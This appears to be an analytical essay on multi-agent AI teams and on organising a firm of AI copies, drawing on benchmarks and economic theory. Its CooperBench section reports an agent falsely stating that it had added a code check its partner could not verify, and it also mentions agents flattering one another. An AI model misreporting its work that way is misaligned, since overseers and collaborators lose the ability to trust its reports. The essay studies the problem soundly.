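In Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, the Stanford computer scientist James Zou says that groups of agents look for a compromise even when every agent knows which of them is the expert. "All the agents are trying to be too agreeable," he says. This would be a serious weakness in a company of copies, because the contract lawyer's six months of experience are useful only if a chip designer defers to the lawyer on contracts.

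### Comparing teams on equal terms

Many studies report that teams of agents do better than one agent. These comparisons are often unfair because the team does more work. If five agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again, the model runs ten times, while the single agent may run only once.

Giving the single agent the same resources as the group can reverse the result. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reviewed nine studies for this effect. In one of them, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. Asking the model five times independently and taking the most common answer gave 74.7%. Debate did 4.5 points better than a single attempt but 3.1 points worse than a vote on the answers the five agents gave before debating.

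Across the nine studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 points lower than single-agent methods that used repeated attempts or a matched budget. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single attempt, the team had no advantage once the single agent also got several attempts.

Even several attempts may be too few for a fair comparison, since reading other agents' messages also takes computing. If K agents debate for T rounds and read one another's latest messages, the number of independent answers that would use the same number of tokens is

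k = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

where r is the share of the tokens in one attempt that the model writes rather than reads. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, this gives 20. The debate should therefore do better than a vote among 20 independent answers before anyone credits the discussion.

Discussion often adds little because messages can provide new evidence about the answer only if the agents know different things. If every agent has read the same text, each message depends only on that text and on chance. Discussion can still help by giving the model more time to work on the problem, but so can further independent attempts.

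Results from ordinary debates are therefore most informative about copies with the same context. They are less informative about a support copy and a chip-design copy, each of which has information the other lacks. But sharing that information doesn't guarantee better answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested debate with the evidence split among the agents, using one model with publicly available weights. The debaters did better than a set of independent answers that used less computation, but worse than agents that received messages with mismatched content, and worse than random guessing among the four options.

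### Work that divides and work that doesn't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on longer tasks that involved searching, planning and using tools. The study ran 260 configurations of nine models and five arrangements on six sets of tasks. The agents in a team were normally copies of one model, and the team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less.

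The researchers tried four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicated and a program simply joined their outputs. In a decentralised team, they discussed the task as equals. A centralised team had a coordinator that assigned and reviewed the work, and a hybrid team had both a coordinator and some direct discussion. The last two columns of the table give the change relative to the single agent's success rate.

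| Task | One agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

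On average, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied enormously between tasks. Financial analysis divides well, because one agent can read the news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. The Minecraft tasks consist of steps that depend on one another. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A team had one agent find the recipe and another check the inventory, which all the agents could already see. The two kinds of task are almost equally complex by Kim and colleagues' measure (0.41 and 0.42), so the benefit of a team seems to depend more on whether the work can be divided than on how hard it is.

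Communication also used up a large part of the fixed budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a centralised team took 27.7. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns for n agents with

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

which gives about 157 turns for ten agents. That is an extrapolation, since the teams behind the formula had no more than four agents. If it holds, doubling a team more than triples the number of turns, and a company that simply put all its copies into one conversation would spend most of its budget on the conversation.

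Searching software for security flaws is also easy to divide among agents, and Anthropic used it to test a much larger team. It gave 45 agents a shared forum, the same instructions and 15 open-source projects to search. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the agents with the forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

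The agents with the forum appear to have found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of the 266 they found were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to search. Within those directories, Anthropic says, the two methods seem comparable in tokens per flaw. The agents with the forum built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such teams to outperform independent agents in the future. The experiment can't show how much the forum contributed, because every group of agents that could search anywhere also had the forum. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so a company that cares about security might want to use both.

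### When one agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's simple model of discussion suggests a reason. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents are right at the start, the expected change after one round is

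(1 − p) × a − p × b

which is negative whenever p is greater than a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the limit is 75%. Discussion would raise the accuracy of agents that start at 60%, but would lower it from 85% to 81% for better ones, because more agents have a right answer to lose. The model assumes that a and b don't depend on how many of the other agents are right, which is unlikely to be true in practice.

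The 45% threshold is a rough guide at best. Single agents succeeded on 62.9% of the office tasks, and the best teams still did slightly better. The link between a single agent's success rate and the effect of adding agents was also no longer statistically significant under a stricter test that accounted for having only six sets of tasks.

Kim and colleagues' full formula for predicting success accounts for about 37% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it (R² = 0.373). It is more useful for choosing an arrangement, as it picked the best of the five in 87% of held-out cases. However, it predicted success rates poorly on whole sets of tasks left out of the fitting, so a company planning to use copies for contract law would have to run its own trial.

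### Who checks the work?

In their most quoted result, Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams with a coordinator amplified them by a factor of 4.4, because the coordinator could catch mistakes before they reached the final answer. This seems like a strong argument for having a coordinator.

These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures created. They don't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often as single agents. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, teams with a coordinator 53.7%, and independent teams 63.0%, about 1.2 times the rate for single agents. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification figure had no significant effect on success.

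The independent teams were also unusually easy to beat because the program that joined their outputs didn't compare the answers or take a vote. A single wrong answer therefore went straight into the result. The clearest benefit of having a coordinator was that teams less often forgot information they had already established, in 8.3% of cases compared with 24.1% for independent teams.

Zou got useful results from a supervised team of agents. According to Science News, he built a virtual laboratory in which one agent acted as a professor, several acted as students and a critic checked everyone's work for mistakes. The team designed proteins to target mutated versions of the virus that causes COVID-19, and laboratory tests confirmed two promising ones. A larger version, the Virtual Biotech, has a chief scientific officer and ten types of scientist that it can copy into thousands of agents. It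 turned records of 55,984 clinical trials into an organised dataset. Each trial's record can be cleaned almost independently of the others, so it is unclear how much of this success came from the supervision and how much from work that divides easily.

Calling one agent the boss isn't enough to make the others follow it. The journalist Evan Ratliff set up a company run by AI agents and told one of them, Kyle, that it was the chief executive, but the software gave Kyle no control over the others. When Ratliff left his agents alone after a chat about their weekends, they kept planning a company outing until they had used up $30 of credit. He then limited how many times each could speak, and they often used their turns to compliment one another.

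### Copies that edit the same program

Most companies would also need copies to build something together, where one agent's work has to fit another's. This is easy to test in software, because a researcher can combine two agents' changes and check whether the program still works.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same program. The features are compatible, but the code for them usually overlaps. The agents work on separate versions of the program and can message each other at any time. A pair succeeds if its combined code passes the tests for both features. Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent assigned both features.

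Success fell further as the group grew. On a set of 46 tasks, the success rate went from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent had its own feature to add, some drop would be expected, because more features would have to work. If two independent features both work 68.6% of the time, four would all work about 47% of the time. The 30.0% result is well below that, though the sample is small.

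The agents used up to 20% of their steps on messages, but messaging made no significant difference to their success. It did help most of the models avoid editing the same lines. When an agent sent a plan at the very start, conflicting edits occurred in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But agents can agree on who edits which lines and still write incompatible code. In one case, the agents divided the lines successfully but never discussed what values their code should use.

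Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the check wasn't in its copy of the code. Its partner couldn't see that copy, so it couldn't verify the report. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as not answering a direct question.

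Giving each copy its own files doesn't always prevent conflicts. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined 715 pairs of changes by coding agents. In 47.3% of the pairs whose text conflicted, the two agents hadn't edited any of the same files. One reason is that agents may start from different versions of the program, so that one agent's version also contains other people's changes. Combined code can also fail without any conflict in the text. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) deals with failures of this kind that happen because an agent worked from out-of-date information.

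### Do newer models work together better?

*CooperBench*, *SILO-BENCH* and the study by Kim and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that newer models have improved at some kinds of teamwork but still lose a lot of performance in others.

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 155 pairs of programming tasks in November. In complementary pairs, the two agents' code has to connect properly. In contradictory pairs, both agents have to change the same code, and their changes clash unless someone designs a solution that works for both tasks. One agent that knew about both tasks succeeded on 86% of complementary pairs and 62% of contradictory ones. Two agents working at the same time, unaware of each other, succeeded on 57% and 16%. By the formula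 from *SILO-BENCH*, they lost 34% and 74% of the single agent's success rate.

Mediratta and colleagues found that telling the agents about each other didn't help significantly. Letting them send messages recovered only a small part of the loss and used more tokens. The agents usually discussed the right subject, but they sometimes read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it, much as in *CooperBench*. When the agents took turns, so that the second could see the first's finished work, they succeeded in around half of cases, which was still worse than one agent with both tasks. Mediratta and colleagues point out that taking turns would be hopeless with a hundred agents, since each would have to wait for the other 99.

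In its largest building experiment, Anthropic compared several generations of Claude. It asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. Each agent could propose changes to the shared program. Anthropic measured how many of these changes the agents merged and how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents.

Groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged a much smaller share of their changes as the groups grew. With 80 agents, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Groups running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but they largely avoided conflicts by having each agent stay in its own files. Only groups running on Sonnet 5 merged most of their changes while their agents worked substantially on the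 same code.

All the games were confusing and hard to learn, and none ran at a playable speed. Anthropic thinks the models have poor taste in games, which more coordination wouldn't fix. Assigning the agents to particular kinds of team, or naming one of them chief executive, made little difference. A high rate of merged changes therefore shows that agents can avoid interfering with one another's work, but not that they can make a good product together.

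The improvement from one model to the next also isn't steady. Mythos 5 scored 85% in the split-facts test, far above every other model, including models that had coordinated well in the game experiment. Anthropic concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence", though it also reports that results in the split-facts test rose with the models' intelligence. Both can be true if training improves some of the necessary habits and misses others. For example, an agent may learn to mention a decisive fact but still fail to read another agent's message before it finishes its own code.

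## How would an organisation made of copies have to be arranged?

A company can also reduce how much its copies have to tell one another by choosing which copy makes which decision. If the copy that finds a fault also decides what to do about it, it doesn't have to report the fault first. The company can either move knowledge to the decision-maker or leave the decision with whoever has the knowledge, and copying makes both options easier, though not equally.

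### One manager that learns everything

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines "mega-Sundar", a central AI named after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai gets filtered reports and can't follow the work of 200,000 employees. Patel would replace Google's 30,000 middle managers with AI copies that plan every product, review every code change and handle all negotiations. Mega-Sundar would keep sending out specialised copies and reabsorbing what they learned. Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for mega-Sundar, partly to simulate the results of big decisions, such as how regulators would respond if Google bought eBay.

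Dai thinks most coordination costs come from differing values, but Patel puts more weight on information. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, a later interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, Patel says that incentives are a smaller part of the problem than bandwidth, and that large organisations struggle mainly to keep to a single coherent vision. Erdil agrees, but adds that human companies may need a shared vision partly because their employees' incentives differ.

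In the company with 1,000 copies, a central manager could read the day's billion tokens once for only about $4,000. But the tokens don't fit in one context window, so the manager would have to be about a thousand agents, each reading one copy's record. Those agents would then have to tell one another what they had read. If each cut its record to a hundredth of its length, and ten more agents read the results and cut them to a hundredth again, a final agent would receive a filtered report much like Pichai's, with 100,000 tokens a day, or 100 for each copy.

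Mega-Sundar could also learn by having its weights updated, as Tesla's self-driving software does with the records of millions of drivers. But training is too slow to teach it about a fault found that morning.

### Hayek's objection

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued against central planning of a whole economy because he thought no central authority could collect the knowledge it would need. He conceded that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but thought that much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing about an idle machine, surplus stock, or a ship about to sail half empty.

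Hayek argued that this knowledge gets lost on the way to the centre because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine what somebody should do. The knowledge also goes out of date. He therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". These problems arise even when everyone is honest, so giving every agent the same goals doesn't solve them.

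The person on the spot still has to coordinate with everyone else, and Hayek thought prices made this possible. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and users all over the world use less. They only need to know how scarce tin has become compared with other things, not what happened to the source.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reassess this argument for an economy with AI that can do all human cognitive work. They think AI weakens it in two ways. First, computers can record and send more local knowledge. A shopkeeper may once have known better than any distant executive that a customer loved peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can find such things in its sales data. Second, the centre can process more information. They cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits a second, whereas a model can take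 in hundreds of thousands of tokens at once.

Their model has a headquarters and N local managers. Let λ be the factor by which central direction multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort, α the share of that return a manager could get without headquarters, and K the number of managers' operations that headquarters can process. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to produce more when

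λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 1,000 managers and α = 0.2, λ must be above 12 to meet the condition if headquarters can process only 100 operations, but only slightly above 1.2 if it can process all 1,000. Central ownership can still be better when λ is lower, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model also supports Hayek, because in it managers who can't transfer what they know should own the equipment that goes with their knowledge. A café manager who owns her ovens still has them if her deal with the franchise company collapses, so she has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. A loyal copy would learn it anyway. The incentive argument for local ownership therefore mostly disappears in a company of copies, but headquarters can still process only a limited amount of information.

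Their historical evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies ran a program that told each store when to mix dough and when to give out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Cheaper information technology may have contributed, but most of the rise came before modern AI. A cookie chain is also an easy case because its stores all do the same thing.

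Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list reasons why an economy run entirely by AI might still leave many decisions to local agents. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to act by itself. Nobody can specify in advance what to do in every situation, and the machines create new situations. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these cases to become a smaller part of the economy.

### Knowledge that nobody has until somebody acts

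Most of Hayek's examples, such as idle machines, surplus stock and half-empty ships, are now easy to put in a database that a central planner can search.

Other knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. A contract-law copy finds out how much a supplier will concede by making an offer and seeing the response. The chip designer learned about the false alarms by running tests and checking circuits that turned out to be sound. Even a central manager that could read everything couldn't have found either fact beforehand. It could order the offer or the test, but each result affects what to try next, so either the work stops after each result until the manager replies, or the copy doing the work decides.

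A human firm may prefer to wait for the boss to decide, because the boss may have better judgement than the person on the spot. If the boss and the negotiator have the same weights, they start with the same judgement, and the negotiator already has the background in its context. Patel's thousands of copied managers fit Hayek's advice rather well, because they put the chief executive's skills wherever the knowledge is. The centre still has to tell them what is happening elsewhere.

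The centre regains an advantage if it runs a much better model. Besiroglu points out in the interview with Patel that a planning AI could be orders of magnitude larger than the agents that carry out its plans, while today's chief executives don't have brains that much bigger than their workers'. An AI firm could also collect data through simple sensors and analyse it centrally, whereas people have to observe and think in the same place. Erdil adds that markets exist partly to give people the right incentives, which AIs may not need.

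All three considerations favour central planning, but Erdil guesses that it is "probably not optimal" after AGI, and says he doesn't think anyone has worked the question through in much detail. Besiroglu is doubtful because a bigger economy is also more complicated, so the amount of information to process grows along with the ability to process it. Patel suggests that Apple, with today's computers, might be able to plan the economy of ancient Uruk but couldn't plan today's world economy. The same applies inside a company, where doubling the number of copies doubles the record that a central manager has to read.

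### Passing up the rare problems

A company can send only some decisions upwards. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) studies firms in which workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists. It shows that such a hierarchy is a natural arrangement when it is costly to match problems with the people who can solve them.

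Workers in such a firm trade the cost of learning against the cost of asking. Suppose W workers each meet a certain problem f times a year. Learning to solve it takes L hours, and asking an expert takes h hours of the two people's time. The yearly totals are

everybody learns: W × L

one expert learns and the others ask: L + W × f × h

In a large firm, asking takes less time than learning if f is less than about L/h. If learning takes 40 hours and asking takes half an hour, everybody should learn to solve a problem that comes up more than 80 times a year and leave rarer ones to the expert.

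Copying can remove this trade-off. If the company trains one copy for 40 hours and then duplicates it, every copy has the skill, and asking another agent for help would only take extra time. A company whose copies all started from the same saved state would have no use for Garicano's hierarchy at first, because nobody higher up would know anything that the agents below didn't. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) also models AI agents as all having the same fixed level of knowledge, but puts them in firms alongside people who know more or less than they do. In the model, when the agents have a typical worker's knowledge, the most knowledgeable people concentrate on helping with the AI's problems. When the agents have an expert's knowledge, the least knowledgeable people ask the AI for help.

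Once the copies have learned different things, they again face a trade-off between asking and learning, but with different numbers. Suppose asking a colleague takes 2,000 tokens, reading a chapter on the problem takes 5,000, and working out the answer takes 100,000. Without a chapter, a copy should keep asking unless the problem will come up more than 50 times. With one, reading takes fewer tokens than asking if the problem will come up at least three times before the end of the session. The company should therefore pass far fewer problems upward than a human firm would.

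A copy still has to pass some problems up to specialists, because its context has limited room. If each copy sets aside 200,000 tokens for chapters, it can hold 40 of them. In a company with 1,000 chapters, ordinary copies would load the 40 they need most often, and 24 kinds of specialist could hold the other 960. This is Garicano's hierarchy with room in the context in place of years of study. A specialist has the same talent as the copy that asks it for help, but has loaded different chapters.

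A hierarchy also needs quick referrals. *The Turing Valley* (2024) explains that in the standard model, where agents can be ranked by how much they know, a hierarchy makes sense only if handling a referral takes less time than doing a new task. If a referral takes a tenth as long as a new task and the copies solve 90% of their problems themselves, one expert can support 100 copies. If the expert first has to read the whole background, a referral may take as long as a new task. The expert could then support only ten copies, and the company would do better to give it new tasks instead. Anthropic has observed that agents spend about as much effort passing on context as acting on it, which suggests that referrals will often be this slow. A copy may do better to load the expert's notes than to explain the case to the expert.

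The company could also use cheap small models for common problems and an expensive large one for the rest. Patel suggests something like this when he compares mega-Sundar and its helpers to a technique in which a small model drafts text and a large one checks it. The large model would know more because of its training, but the workers would no longer all be copies of one model.

Human groups take time to find the right division of labour. Klockmann, von Schenk and von Siemens (2021) tested Garicano's idea in a laboratory, in groups where one member sometimes had to acquire rare knowledge and stand ready to help the others. Most groups eventually coordinated on an efficient arrangement, but some settled on an inefficient one. An operator can skip this stage by assigning roles to copies in their instructions, provided it knows in advance which problems will be rare.

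### Divisions that trade with each other

The loyal divisions that Dai borrowed from Robin Hanson need to communicate much less with the centre. In *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares twelve separate public companies with the same twelve run as divisions of one company. Each division keeps its own accounts, and its manager's pay depends on its results. Investors can buy shares that track a single division. The chief executive mostly leaves the divisions alone.

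In theory, a large firm's divisions should do at least as well as separate companies. But Hanson reads profit data as suggesting that the largest firms are usually too big and would do better if they split up. Either divisions can't reproduce the accounts, monitoring and incentives of separate firms, or chief executives won't let them. Hanson finds the second explanation more plausible, because a chief executive who leaves the divisions alone has less to do and should perhaps earn less than their managers. A reader's comment at Overcoming Bias adds an explanation from the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, that a new top layer of management encourages divisions to compete for its favour, and the harm from this may outweigh the benefits of coordination.

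Loyal copies would remove the chief executive's vanity and the lobbying. Overcoming Bias, following the economist Oliver Williamson, lists four handicaps of large firms, and two of them would remain to some degree because they can affect even agents with perfect motives. Employees have trouble understanding the purpose of what the company does, and information gets distorted as it passes between layers.

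Dai adds efficient internal prices. Suppose the support and chip-design departments share computers, and an extra hour of computer time is worth $20 to support and $50 to chip design. At an internal price of $30, chip design buys hours from support, and neither has to explain its work to the other. Loyal departments have no reason to lie about these values, but they can still get them wrong.

Prices work well for allocating computer time but poorly for sharing lessons. If the price of testing hours rises, nobody learns from it that the testing tool gives false alarms on one type of circuit. A division also can't judge what a note is worth until it has read it, and charging for notes would discourage divisions from reading them, even though sending them costs almost nothing. So the divisions would still need a shared memory, and the company would still have to work out who should read what.

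### What replaces competition?

Rohin Shah objected that divisions of one company no longer compete with other firms, so they all "live or die as a group". The company could no longer learn by watching which firms succeed at each job, though Shah guessed that this loss was small. Dai replied that each division can keep a separate profit-and-loss account, and the company can close any division whose losses exceed its benefit to the rest, though he conceded that this benefit may be hard to judge. Shah thought Dai had a good point, but had been imagining that each division would become a monopoly in its own area. An inefficient division would then survive because the company had nothing to replace it with. He wasn't sure this would happen.

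A company of copies could create its own competition by giving two teams the same job. It can start the second team in minutes, but it has to pay for both. If the teams have the same weights, they may also make the same mistake, and comparing their work won't reveal it.

Even a contest between different models needs a way to judge the winner. The writer Gwern Branwen, whom Patel cites, argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that fast planning needs a slower check from outside. A company's internal plans use far more information than a market does, but they can be badly biased. Bankruptcy is an unbiased test of whether the company produces more than it uses, but it is a very slow way to learn. A company makes millions or billions of decisions and receives one bit of feedback, which doesn't identify the bad ones.

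The imaginary company could make this mistake if its support department earned an internal payment for every complaint it closed. The department's accounts might show a healthy profit while customers left. Even if every division were honest and all the internal prices were consistent, the company would discover the problem only from its sales. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel accepts that a company that grows too large risks planning for conditions that no longer match the market. This is one reason he doesn't think a single firm will inevitably take over the economy. He also expects a worse principal-agent problem between the AIs that run the firm and its shareholders, who would know almost nothing about what it was doing.

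Gwern notes that companies vary and some fail, but a successful company can't reproduce itself because it consists of people. Patel thinks AI firms could, which would let good organisations spread quickly. One of his readers, commenting at Dwarkesh Podcast, warned that if every firm copies the best model, firms will hardly differ and selection will have little effect. The reader asked whether science would be better today if it had been "a 400-year swarm of Isaac Newtons".

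### How many copies should there be?

Another reader at Dwarkesh Podcast questioned whether a firm would want so many agents. A firm with a fixed sum to spend on a project can give it all to one agent or split it among n agents, each of which gets 1/n of the tokens. Splitting the money finishes the project sooner, but the firm gets no more work for it, and somewhat less once the agents use tokens to talk to each other. The reader guessed that AI agents would usually be fast enough for firms to care more about cost than speed, and so to choose a single agent.

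Suppose a project needs w tokens of useful work, each agent processes v tokens a day, and the agents spend a share q of their tokens on coordination. Then

total tokens used = w/(1 − q)

days needed = w/(n × v × (1 − q))

If a project needs 100 million tokens of work and each agent can use a million tokens a day, one agent takes 100 days. Ten agents that spend a fifth of their tokens on coordination take 12.5 days and use 25% more tokens in total. A company racing to release a chip would accept the extra tokens to finish sooner. For a project with no deadline, one agent uses fewer tokens and keeps everything it learns in one set of notes.

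The objection is weaker for work that involves waiting. An agent uses no tokens while it waits for a supplier to answer an offer, which may take three days, so a company can run 50 negotiations at once for about the same price as running them one after another. Some jobs also benefit from several independent attempts. Budgets also grow if the firm makes money. Erdil says in the interview with Patel that a company with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies and also train a better model, so its output more than doubles. That is a reason to buy more computing rather than to divide a fixed amount among more agents.

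The best number of copies therefore depends on how urgent the work is, how easily it can be split up, and how much the copies would have to explain to each other. A human firm faces the same choice, but with different trade-offs.

| | Human firm | Firm of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Finding someone can take months, and a new employee in a difficult job may need six more to become productive | A trained worker starts within minutes for the price of the computing, but still needs the firm's own notes |
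| Honesty of reports | Employees may hide failures or exaggerate to protect their pay and position | Copies with shared goals have less reason to mislead, but conflicting instructions can give them one, and honest mistakes remain |
| Reading speed | A few hundred words a minute | Up to about 750,000 words at once, though 1,000 copies write that much in under two minutes |
| Cost of explaining a task | High for a newcomer, low for a colleague who has years of background | Low for anything covered in training, but each new session needs the background again |
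| Variety of judgement | People with different histories make different mistakes | Copies share blind spots unless the firm gives them different information or uses several models |
| Retention of knowledge | People remember from day to day, but take what they know with them when they leave | The firm can keep a saved agent indefinitely, but loses whatever nobody saved at the end of a session |
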